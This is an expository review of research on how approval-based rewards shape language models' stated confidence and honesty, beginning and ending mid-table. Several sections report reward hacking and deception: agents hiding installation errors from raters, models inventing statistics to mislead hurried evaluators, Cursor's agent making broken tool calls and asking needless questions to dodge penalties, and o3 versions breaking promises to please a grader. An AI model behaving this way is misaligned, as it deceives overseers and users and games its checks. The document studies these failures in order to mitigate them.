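|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 0.208 | 0.173 | 0.222 | 93% | 94% | 100% |
| Common misconceptions | 0.461 | 0.425 | 0.548 | 87% | 89% | 99% |
| Professional knowledge | 0.431 | 0.408 | 0.495 | 91% | 91% | 100% |
| Science | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.096 | 97% | 98% | 100% |

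Ordinary RLHF made the model more accurate and barely changed its stated confidence, so the gap between the two shrank. Accuracy doesn't always improve like this. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that RLHF raised human approval but hardly improved correctness. In that case, accuracy would not rise enough to offset even a small increase in stated confidence.

When the reward model could see the confidence scores, the model being trained learned to claim near-certainty about almost everything, so its scores were almost no help in telling right answers from wrong ones. On these four sets of questions, a randomly chosen right answer had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 50% to 52% of the time, about the same as chance.

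Leng and colleagues also kept the prompts the same and retrained the reward model to score high confidence above low confidence on good responses, and low above high on bad ones. With this reward model, the ECE was 0.121 instead of 0.222 on common-sense questions, and 0.385 instead of 0.495 on professional knowledge. This comes close to the test for selection described at the start, because the starting model and the questions stayed the same and only the reward for confidence changed. It is the best evidence here that an approval reward can teach a model to overstate its confidence.

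This evidence doesn't show that every approval reward worsens calibration. For Mistral-7B, which was trained with a different reward model, either kind of training usually raised or lowered the ECE by less than 0.03. The preference for high numerical confidence scores was found in reward models, which had probably seen few such scores in training. That finding doesn't establish whether human raters would prefer a bad answer with a stated confidence of 9 to the same answer with a stated confidence of 2.

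### Training a model to agree with mistakes

Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with people even when they are wrong, might damage calibration too, because a model that learns to favour its user's mistakes could become more confident in them. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* tried to produce this effect by training Qwen3-8B on prompts that contained a planted wrong answer. An automatic rule gave the model 1 point for agreeing with that answer, −1 for contradicting it and 0.2 for hedging, plus up to 0.5 for words expressing great certainty.

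In the paper, the model's expected calibration error (ECE) after 750 steps of sycophantic GRPO training was 0.103, based on the probabilities it assigned to options A to D on 1,000 multiple-choice questions. The ECE was 0.097 before training and 0.099 for a copy trained on correct trivia answers instead. If the sycophantic training had made no difference, gaps this large would occur by chance about four times in ten. The 95% interval around 0.103 runs from 0.082 to 0.135, so the experiment was unlikely to detect a change of 0.006.

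The paper predicts that longer training would cause the "collapse" in its title, but its results don't establish that one has begun. It emphasizes that after a standard correction, fitted on 200 of the questions, the sycophantic model had a slightly higher ECE (0.042) than the copy trained on trivia (0.037). But the untrained model's ECE after the same correction was 0.060, worse than either.

The null result also doesn't rule out that rewarding sycophancy harms calibration. Before training, the model had corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts, and a short run may not have been enough to change that. The training also rewarded certain-sounding words, but the test measured expected calibration error (ECE) from the probabilities of four letters, so the model could have learned to write "definitely" in every reply without affecting the ECE.

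### A length penalty that backfired

Developers often try to correct known biases in a reward model. Reward models tend to favour long answers, for instance, so a developer may take points off for length. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue that this can replace one bias with another. They trained Llama 3.2 3B on general instructions with GRPO and a strong public reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens of response. They repeated each run four times with different random seeds, then asked the models to answer trivia questions and state the probability that each answer was right.

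| | Before | RLHF alone | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Accuracy on trivia | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| ECE | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

RLHF alone did not change calibration, which agrees with Leng and colleagues' result for ordinary prompts. In both experiments, the training prompts produced few stated probabilities for the reward model to score, so its bias had few chances to affect training.

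The experiment doesn't establish that RLHF is harmless. The starting model had already been through its developer's own post-training and was already 25 percentage points overconfident, and the experiment doesn't show what caused that overconfidence. The run also lasted only 600 steps and changed only a small set of added weights.

The strongest penalty made calibration much worse. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points with RLHF alone to 43 points. Lamparth and colleagues describe this as pressure moving from length to confidence, but 15 of the 19 added points came from lost accuracy. The model was wrong more often, and its stated confidence changed little. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't fall, so the model hadn't become less capable across the board. The four runs with the strongest penalty also varied considerably, with a 95% interval for trivia accuracy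 from 29% to 52%.

Their theory does explain how removing one bias can feed another. Suppose a reward model adds up an answer's length, confidence and quality, and only quality matters to the developer. If the three vary across the starting model's answers in a bell-shaped pattern, training with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ shifts the average of each by its covariance with the total reward, divided by $\beta$. Taking length out of the reward therefore changes the other two averages by

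$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\text{length},\text{confidence})}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{quality}} = -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\text{length},\text{quality})}{\beta}.$$

If the starting model's longer answers tend to contain more hedges, the first covariance is negative and confidence rises. If its longer answers also tend to be better, quality falls. This would fit the experiment, since hedges add length and a length penalty reduces the reward for longer answers, but the researchers didn't test that link directly.

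Both covariances depend on the model being trained. Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed collection of answers, often from other models, whose covariances may differ. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from such a collection can distinguish between a correction that works, one that moves the bias to another feature and one that lowers quality, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer. Developers can instead train a model on the corrected reward and measure the confidence, sycophancy and accuracy of its answers as well as their length. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published methods and found none with enough reported results to rule out a moved bias.

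### Few measurements on current models

Most of the evidence so far comes from small open models or commercial models from 2023. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the technical reports and model cards of nine more recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, though they say they may have missed isolated cases. The earlier GPT-4 report did include a plot of calibration before and after post-training.

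Outsiders can question a finished model, as Arghal and colleagues did with gpt-oss-120b, but they usually can't question the version from before RLHF, so they can't tell how much of any overconfidence the ratings caused. The companies that train these models have both versions, and many of the tests they already run mark each answer right or wrong. To measure the effect, they would only have to record the model's confidence as well, preferably both the probability it assigns to each answer and the confidence it states when asked.

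## When users' approval and actions are the reward

In the experiments on human ratings described so far, raters and reward models could usually read the whole response. But when an AI agent installs software or edits a large program, people don't see most of its work, and they judge it by a log, a summary or the finished product. If some failures don't show up in what people see, rewarding the agent for approval can encourage it to hide them.

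### Raters who see only a log

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed RLHF in this situation. Their rater compares two logs, considers what might have happened in each and how likely each possibility is, and tends to prefer the log with the higher expected value. The training program treats these choices as if the rater had seen everything, so it learns to reward work that looks good in the log.

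In their main example, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA. Installing both is worth 11 to the person, and installing only the drivers is worth 1. If the agent installs the drivers but the CUDA installation fails, the result is worth −4. The agent can also run the CUDA installation with error messages switched off. If the installation then fails, the log mentions only the drivers, just as if the agent had stopped there. Suppose this hidden failure is worth −5, because the person dislikes not being told.

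Suppose the CUDA installation works half the time, and a rater who sees the short log thinks there is a 50% chance that it hides a failure. The rater then values the short log at −2, halfway between 1 and −5.

| What the agent does | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 |

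A hidden failure is worse for the person than a visible one, but it looks better to the rater, at −2 instead of −4. RLHF therefore favours hiding errors. More generally, let $s$ be the rater's suspicion that a short log conceals a failure, and let $r$ be the extra harm from hiding it. The short log looks better than a visible failure when

$$1 - s(5+r) > -4, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad s < \frac{5}{5+r}.$$

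With $r = 1$, an agent gets more reward for hiding errors than for showing them unless the rater is more than 83% sure that something went wrong. Lang and colleagues trained simple agents on simulated ratings, and the agents switched from hiding errors to showing them at exactly the point the formula predicts.

As in the games that Emmons and colleagues studied, a person who knew the agent's policy would not be misled. They would value every short log at −5, so the agent would earn more by showing the error. But a reward model trained on earlier ratings still reflects what the raters believed when they gave them.

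A rater can also be too suspicious. Suppose the CUDA installation works only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop after the drivers, and the rater is 90% sure that a short log conceals a failure. Stopping is worth 1, but the rater values it at −4.4. Trying to install CUDA with errors visible is worth −2.5 on average, and the rater values it correctly. RLHF therefore favours an attempt that will probably fail, because the rater can see that it conceals nothing.

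Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*: the agent accepts a worse result so that the person underestimates its work less. They call the hidden errors *deceptive inflation*, because the person overestimates the work more and the agent earns more reward as a result. They prove that at least one of the two must occur whenever the policy that looks best and the policy that is best come apart, provided that the same events always produce the same log. The proof starts from an identity that holds for any policy:

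$$\text{apparent value} - \text{true value} = \text{average overestimate} - \text{average underestimate}.$$

Moving from the best policy to the best-looking one raises the apparent value and lowers the true value, so the apparent value minus the true value increases. That can happen only if people overestimate the work more or underestimate it less.

Unlike the interference that Emmons and colleagues studied, hiding errors here makes the result worse for the person and increases the AI's reward only because that reward depends on what the rater believes.

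Developers could try to correct for this by accounting for the rater's limited view in the training program. Lang and colleagues tried this correction in four small tests. It produced the best behaviour in three, though the researchers attribute one of those results to luck. In the fourth, the agent still hid errors. A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages, so developers can't tell from ratings whether the person values the two cases differently. They would also need to know what each rater would infer from each log.

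### Evaluators with three minutes

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* reports a test in which people had too little time to check everything. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The researchers compared the decisions about answers with labels from readers who had no time limit, and the decisions about programs with the results of a much larger set of tests.

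For the questions, the researchers trained Llama 2 7B with either of two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general chatbot ratings. For the programs, they trained a small coding model with an automatic stand-in for a hurried evaluator, which rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' accuracy before | Evaluators' accuracy after | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
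|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | 6.0 | 57.1% | 41.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 59.2% | 51.8% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 68.7% | 54.3% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate. With the specific reward model, evaluators did worse than chance, even though they could read the passage. The trained model defended wrong answers with convincing invented statistics and selective quotations. On the other task, faulty programs became harder to read and often passed all the tests that evaluators wrote, including one that passed only 27% of the full set. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed rewards caused much of the problem.

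The results for the questions are now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the study's code cut the passages to about a tenth of their average length during training. In 86% to 88% of cases, the shortened passage didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models didn't receive the passage. The model therefore had little chance to become more accurate and could raise its reward mainly by arguing more convincingly.

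Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they found no sign that the model was exploiting the reward model.

They attribute the original problem entirely to the missing text, but their control experiment doesn't support this. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, yet they still saw no exploitation, which they defined as reward rising while accuracy falls. So the newer model or the reasoning step must have made some difference too. Their definition would also miss a model that became more convincing without becoming more or less accurate, which was the original concern. They didn't repeat the part of the study with human evaluators.

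The code also shortened about a third of the programming problems and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun this experiment, but they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of its result.

The original researchers defend their design in a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique. They point out that many developers shorten long texts to save computing power, and that real raters can't check long articles in a few minutes. The second point is a reasonable defence of a reward model that can't see the passage, but it doesn't justify hiding the passage from the model that has to answer, since an AI normally knows more about its work than the rater does. The programming result is stronger evidence that a superficial check can teach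 a model to produce errors that people miss.

Chandna and colleagues accept that using approval as a reward creates an incentive to mislead. They distinguish users from the paid annotators who provide the ratings in ordinary RLHF, and say that training on users' feedback has already led to misleading behaviour in commercial systems.

### A new version every five hours

Cursor, a company that makes programming software, trains its coding agent Composer on users' reactions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe the process:

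1. Users work with the current version of the agent.
2. Cursor turns their responses into rewards, using billions of tokens of interactions.
3. A training update adjusts the model.
4. Cursor runs the new version through a set of tests to check that it hasn't become worse.
5. If the results are good, users get the new version.

The cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the training data come from the version Cursor is updating. Simulated environments can reproduce a user's computer fairly well, but Jackson and colleagues say the user is much harder to simulate. Training on live reactions avoids the errors that come from simulating people, as Shu and colleagues did to train their hints.

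Cursor compared versions of its agent on live users. The agent's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These improvements are modest, and Cursor doesn't give the original rates. The agent also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards.

The first involved tool calls, the commands an agent uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally threw out training examples that contained an invalid call. Composer began making broken calls on tasks it would probably fail, which avoided a negative reward. Suppose a success scores 1 and a failure scores −1. On a task with a 30% chance of success, an honest attempt scores −0.4 on average, while a broken call scores 0.

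Training could encourage broken calls even though Cursor had removed them from the data, probably because failed attempts made valid calls less likely on hard tasks. The probabilities of all possible outputs add up to 100%, so lowering the probability of valid calls would have raised that of broken ones. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls in the data and giving them a negative reward.

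This remedy is weaker on long tasks, where one bad call among hundreds hardly changes the final reward. For a later model, described in *Composer 2.5*, Cursor added a hint, such as a list of the available tools, at the point of the mistake. It then trained the model towards the output it favoured when given the hint. Cursor used the same method to improve how the model communicates.

### Questions in place of risky edits

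Composer also learned to avoid bad rewards by asking the user for clarification when an edit was risky. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, so it couldn't lose reward over code it hadn't written.

Cursor doesn't publish its actual rewards, but suppose the agent earns 1 if the user keeps its edit, loses 1 if the user rejects it, and earns 0 for asking a question. If the agent has a 40% chance of getting the edit right, making the edit earns −0.2 on average. The agent therefore does better by asking a question, even if the request is perfectly clear and the difficulty lies in the code. If the user's answer doesn't improve the agent's chances, asking another question still earns more than trying the edit.

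Some clarifying questions are useful. Most users would gladly answer one if their answer raised the chance of a good edit from 40% to 90%. But Jackson and colleagues say that, because of a quirk in their reward, the incentive to ask never reversed. Edits would have become much rarer if nobody had stepped in. AI Beat's *The agent learns to dodge* (2026) describes the result as an agent that seemed cautious and annoying to its users. Cursor noticed the trend through its own monitoring and changed the reward function, though it doesn't explain how.

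An unnecessary question resembles a false report of uncertainty. It suggests that the agent doesn't know what the user wants, when the agent is actually unsure whether it can do the task. The user may spend time rewording a clear request instead of taking over or preparing to check the code carefully. A more accurate report would be "I understand the request, but there is only a 40% chance that my edit will work."

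Here, an approval reward taught an agent to appear less sure, whereas the fee in Arghal and colleagues' game encouraged bluffing. The comparison is limited because Cursor didn't measure Composer's estimates of its chances of success or of how clear the requests were.

### Errors that users can't see

Jackson and colleagues argue that it is harder for a model to get away with cheating when it trains on real users. Cheating in a simulation earns a higher score, but real users want their code to work, so they complain or reject the result. Developers can then treat each trick as a kind of bug report. The paper also argues that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition.

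This works for tricks that users notice and dislike straight away, such as repeatedly asking questions or failing to open a file. But users may not notice a security hole, or a calculation that goes wrong only in unusual cases. Composer usually received feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so an edit could earn a good reward even if it caused a bug that appeared a week later.

For example, compare two styles of code:

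| | Plain style | Opaque style |
|---|---|---|
| Edits with a bug | 20% | 30% |
| Bugs that the user notices in time | three-quarters | one-third |
| Edits that the user rejects | 15% | 10% |
| Edits that the user keeps | 85% | 90% |

If users reject only the edits in which they notice a bug, the reward favours the opaque style, even though it produces 50% more bugs. Users would also keep edits more often and complain less, and Cursor reported both of these changes. So we can't tell from those figures alone whether Composer's code improved or its mistakes became harder to spot. Cursor's tests before each release are a separate check, but only for the kinds of error they cover.

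Cursor says it found the excess questions by tracking how often the agent made edits, not through users' complaints. This kind of monitoring works when developers know what to measure, and questions are easier to count than undiscovered bugs.

Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work alone for longer, with users returning every few hours or less often. They think feedback will be rarer but clearer, because users will judge a complete result instead of a single edit. Judging the complete result would help if it is easy to test. Otherwise, users will have seen even less of the work behind it, like a rater who sees only a log.

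### Models that follow the grader

Composer could learn its tricks without knowing how Cursor calculated its rewards. A model that forms beliefs about the grader, the process that scores its outputs, could also adapt its behaviour to what it thinks the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in four versions of OpenAI's o3, taken from different stages of a training run that aimed to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training.

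*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a summary written for OpenAI's research blog, describes a user asking a late version of a model for a random odd number. Stray data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

Prompts like this are an unreliable test because a model may treat them as a test and behave well for that reason. The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs by further training two copies of each version on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded single quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the copies then write code differently, the difference shows whose preference the model follows.

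The conflict between the grader and the leadership is essential because, if the documents described only the grader's taste, a helpful model might assume that users shared it and change its code to please them.

Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. When the documents set any two of the other three against each other, the results changed much less over training. The shift was therefore specific to the grader, and a general tendency to obey whatever the documents described wouldn't explain it.

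Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty instead of quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, but it couldn't finish its task without that tool. One set of documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty, and the other set said the opposite.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
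|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any of the documents, so the documents didn't teach it to do this. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty nearly eliminated the behavior, even though the documents that said so also said that the leadership wanted the task finished. The pattern was similar in a test where the model could falsify figures in a report to regulators. This test is closer to the false reports at issue here because the figures describe the state of the world.

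Højmark and colleagues tested their method on models they had trained to please a particular party. It correctly identified the models trained to please the grader and the leadership. It did less well with the one trained to please users, which sided slightly with the grader in three of four tests. They blame that model's training, since the original model already leaned towards the grader. The method also gave higher scores to two models another group had trained to cheat on coding tasks.

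The evidence for growth over training comes from a single run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks. The grader in the documents was an automatic program, and the researchers didn't ask the model how confident it was. Still, if a model's honesty about its confidence depended on the grader in the same way, it could be well calibrated when it expected someone to check its accuracy and exaggerate its confidence when it expected only the user's approval to count.

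## Paying for accurate confidence with scoring rules

A developer can reward honest confidence directly. The model states a confidence with each answer, an automatic check marks the answer right or wrong, and a scoring rule compares the confidence with the result. With a well-chosen rule, the model gets the most reward by reporting its confidence honestly. This holds when the model answers alone, but it can fail when a person acts on the stated confidence.

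### One reward for the answer and the confidence

Let $p$ be the chance that an answer is right and $q$ the confidence the model states. A reward for correctness alone averages $p$ whatever $q$ is, so it gives the model no incentive to state any particular confidence.

Damani and colleagues subtract the Brier score from this reward, a method they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). A right answer then earns $1-(1-q)^2$ and a wrong one $-q^2$. The expected reward is

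$$p\left[1-(1-q)^2\right] - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

For any given answer, this is highest at $q = p$, so a model does best by reporting its confidence honestly. It then earns $p^2$ on average, which grows with $p$, so it should also give the answer most likely to be right. Suppose answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B 30%. Giving A with 70% confidence earns 0.49 on average, giving A with 100% confidence earns 0.40, and giving B with 30% confidence earns 0.09.

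Under RLCR's formula, the reward for extra accuracy depends on how accurate the model already is. Raising $p$ from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03 to the reward, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. A reward for correctness alone adds 0.10 in both cases. RLCR therefore rewards a model less for improving on questions it will mostly get wrong.

### Results on familiar and unfamiliar questions

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 trivia questions that each require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had to guess. They also trained a separate copy on 15,000 math problems.

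| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy, correctness reward | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE before training | ECE, correctness reward | ECE, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | similar trivia | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Trivia | six other sets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics | five other sets | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.25 |

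RLCR made the model much better calibrated with little loss of accuracy. The model trained only for correctness almost always reported near-certainty, so its ECE of 0.46 on the six unfamiliar sets was practically the same as its error rate. On one of those sets, every method got about 90% of the questions right, so this model's constant high confidence happened to look well calibrated.

RLCR's lower calibration error came mostly from its reward, though its prompt also told the model to discuss its doubts before stating a confidence. Giving the correctness-trained model the same instructions only lowered its ECE on trivia from 0.37 to 0.34. When the RLCR model skipped the discussion, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09.

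An ECE above 0.2 on unfamiliar questions is still large. When the researchers sampled several answers to the same question, the RLCR model's confidence in answers that couldn't all be right often added up to more than 100%. The benefit also varied between models. On trivia, OLMo 2 had an ECE of 0.09 with RLCR and 0.38 with the correctness reward, while Qwen3-8B had 0.23 with RLCR and 0.36 with the correctness reward.

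### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

A model can be perfectly calibrated by giving wrong answers on purpose and stating 0% confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier score alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with no confidence, and both its accuracy and ECE fell to zero. RLCR removes this incentive because a deliberately wrong answer earns 0, while an honest attempt earns $p^2$.

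Some scoring rules impose penalties too large for the correctness term to offset. If the logarithmic score replaces the Brier score, a right answer with stated confidence $q$ gets $1+\ln q$ and a wrong one gets $\ln(1-q)$. An honest attempt with a 30% chance of being right then scores −0.31 on average, so the model does better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with confidence near zero, which scores about 0. An honest attempt scores higher only when the model is at least 65% sure.

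Damani and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a guessing game in which a model saw up to five random draws from five options and predicted the next one. When trained with the logarithmic score, the model gave an invalid answer with 0% confidence nearly every time. When trained with RLCR, it was right 34% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02. On the trivia questions, however, the model trained with the logarithmic score still gave real answers and reached 59.5% accuracy, which shows that training doesn't always find a loophole in the reward.

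Tan and colleagues call this behaviour confidence reward hacking, and they worked out which rewards rule it out. Let $f(q)$ be the reward for a right answer stated with confidence $q$, and $g(q)$ the reward for a wrong one. Their conditions amount to the following:

1. $q f'(q) + (1-q)\,g'(q) = 0$ for every $q$ between 0 and 1.
2. As $q$ rises, $f$ never falls and $g$ never rises.
3. At confidence near zero, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one, so $f(0) \ge g(0)$.

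Under the first condition, if a model whose true chance of being right is $q$ states slightly more than $q$, its expected gain on right answers cancels its expected loss on wrong ones. The expected reward is therefore flat at the honest report, and the second condition makes this point a maximum.

The third condition ensures that an honest model never earns less for an answer that is more likely to be correct. If its answer is correct with probability $p$, the model earns an average of $V(p) = p f(p) + (1-p)\,g(p)$. Because of the first condition, the slope of $V$ is $f(p) - g(p)$. This difference never decreases as $p$ grows, so if it isn't negative at $p = 0$, it isn't negative anywhere, and $V$ never decreases.

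Weighting the Brier score by $k$ gives $f(q) = 1 - k(1-q)^2$ and $g(q) = -kq^2$. The slopes are $2k(1-q)$ and $-2kq$, which satisfy the first two conditions for any positive $k$. But $f(0) = 1-k$ and $g(0) = 0$, so the third holds only if $k \le 1$. RLCR uses $k = 1$, the largest weight that meets this condition. With $k = 2$, an honest attempt at a question with $p = 0.3$ earns $0.3 - 2(0.21) = -0.12$, and the model does better to give up on any question where its chance of being correct is below 50%.

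Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B on trivia questions with missing paragraphs, like those in the RLCR study. The table shows how often the model was right.

| Reward | Both needed paragraphs present | One missing | Both missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Minus the Brier score (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
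| Plus the logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

As the theory predicts, a reward that doubled the Brier score reduced the model's right answers by about a sixth on the easiest questions and by more than half on the hardest, compared with a reward for correctness alone. The same reward reduced accuracy to zero on one set of difficult mathematics problems but made almost no difference on another set of mathematics problems. Tan and colleagues note that developers could easily miss selective hacking, because overall accuracy may rise during training even while the model gives up on some questions.

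Passing the test doesn't guarantee good training either. Training with the Brier-log hybrid, a reward that meets all three conditions, reached only 33% on the easiest of the difficult mathematics problems, compared with 53% when rewarding correctness alone. This may be partly because the hybrid gives a weak incentive to try. For small $p$, an honest attempt earns about $p^2/2$, half as much as under RLCR.

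### Mistakes in one direction can cost more

Training never quite reaches the ideal report, so it matters how the reward treats small errors. RLCR penalises overstating and understating confidence by ten points equally. Tan and colleagues constructed other rewards that also meet their conditions but penalise one of these errors more heavily. The Brier-log hybrid, for example, gives a reward of $q$ for a right answer and $q + \ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one, so it penalises confident mistakes very heavily. At the other extreme, the Overconfidence-$k$ family approaches a reward for correctness alone as $k$ grows.

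Their formulas give these average losses for a model with a 70% chance of being right:

| Reward | Loss from saying 60% | Loss from saying 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.0013 | 0.0011 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.0056 | 0.0049 |
| RLCR | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.0137 | 0.0216 |

In experiments with three small models, confidence generally fell relative to accuracy as the researchers moved down this spectrum. On one mathematics set, Qwen 2.5 was most overconfident when rewarded for correctness alone, slightly less so under Overconfidence-1000, and well calibrated under both RLCR and the hybrid. One model, which often broke the required answer format, was an exception to the general trend. Honest reporting remains optimal under every one of these rewards, so the spectrum only affects which way an imperfectly trained model errs. A developer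 couldn't use it to make a fully trained model exaggerate for a sceptical reader.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, tried to reduce the overconfidence that RLCR leaves on unfamiliar questions. Their model outputs one confidence, $q$, in its answer and another, $r$, in its reasoning. The reward is RLCR's minus a multiple of $(q-r)^2$ when the answer is right, or minus a multiple of $r^2$ when it is wrong. They trained the model on mathematics, then tested it on other kinds of questions.

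| Model | ECE, correctness reward | ECE, RLCR | ECE, RL-ARC | Accuracy, correctness reward | Accuracy, RLCR | Accuracy, RL-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 47.6% | 46.0% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 47.2% | 51.0% | 51.6% |
| Llama-8B | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 40.5% | 42.1% | 43.3% |

RL-ARC also kept more of the accuracy gained in training than RLCR did. Llama-8B solved 59.5% of the math problems with the correctness reward, 52.1% with RLCR and 56.7% with RL-ARC.

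Lee and Lee credit the attention to reasoning, but their formula also has a simpler effect. If both multiples equal $\lambda$, the most profitable confidence in an answer is

$$q = \frac{p}{1+\lambda p(1-p)},$$

which is always below $p$ for uncertain answers. A model that is right 70% of the time should say 68.6% if $\lambda = 0.1$ and 57.9% if $\lambda = 1$. The reward is therefore not a proper scoring rule, because it pays for modest understatement. Applied to models that overclaim on unfamiliar questions, a push downwards would improve calibration even if the model learned nothing about the quality of its reasoning.

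### A score averaged over cautious and bold users

People differ in how sure they want an AI to be before it answers. *Behavioural calibration* means that a model answers only when its chance of being right exceeds a threshold $t$ set by the user. A reward that encourages this gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and $-t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer. At $t = 0.8$, a wrong answer loses 4 points, so answering has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only when the model's chance of being right is above 80%.

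In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) first put a random threshold in each training prompt, but this failed. The model's refusals hardly changed with the threshold, and it refused too often even when told that mistakes carried no penalty.

They then had the model state a confidence $q$, and treated it as answering every user with a threshold up to $q$ and declining the rest. After they rescaled the reward to lie between −1 and 1, a refusal was worth $2t-1$. Averaged over evenly spread thresholds, a right answer earns

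$$\int_0^q 1\,dt + \int_q^1 (2t-1)\,dt = 2q - q^2,$$

and a wrong one earns $-q^2$. These are exactly RLCR's payments. Tan and colleagues prove that every reward meeting their conditions is an average of this kind, with some weighting of the thresholds and perhaps fixed amounts added for right and wrong answers.

Wu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics. They measured how much its ratio of right to wrong answers improved, on a logarithmic scale, when it could decline questions according to users' thresholds instead of answering everything. On BeyondAIME, a set of hard competition problems, the gain was 0.806, compared with 0.207 for GPT-5. If the logarithms are natural, the ratio grew about 2.2-fold for the small model and 1.2-fold for GPT-5. The measure compares each model with itself, so the larger gain doesn't mean the small model solved more problems. On factual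 questions, which it hadn't been trained on, the small model's calibration error was similar to those of Grok-4 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, although it answered far fewer correctly.

### When the confidence changes the result

The average over users also shows how RLCR relates to a team reward. This comparison and the calculations below combine the papers' rewards with the threshold model, and don't come from any of the papers themselves. In the threshold model, a partner who is right with probability $h$ when working alone follows advice if its stated confidence is at least $t$.

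The ideal partner has $t = h$. Suppose the AI serves many such partners, with abilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. Their average chance of being right is

$$pq + \int_q^1 h\,dh = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(2pq - q^2\right).$$

The term in brackets is RLCR's expected reward, so a team reward averaged over these partners would favour the same honest reports. The incentive to misreport comes from partners whose threshold doesn't match their ability.

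Damani and colleagues' proof that honesty is optimal relies on the premise that the correctness term "does not depend on $q$", the AI's stated confidence. This premise holds when the reward is based on the AI's own answer, but not when it is based on the team's result, because the stated confidence determines whether the partner uses the answer.

Let the reward be 1 if the pair is right, minus $k$ times the Brier score of the AI's report. If $p$ lies between $h$ and $t$, the two reports worth comparing earn

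$$\begin{aligned}
\text{honest } (q=p):&\quad h - k\,p(1-p) \\
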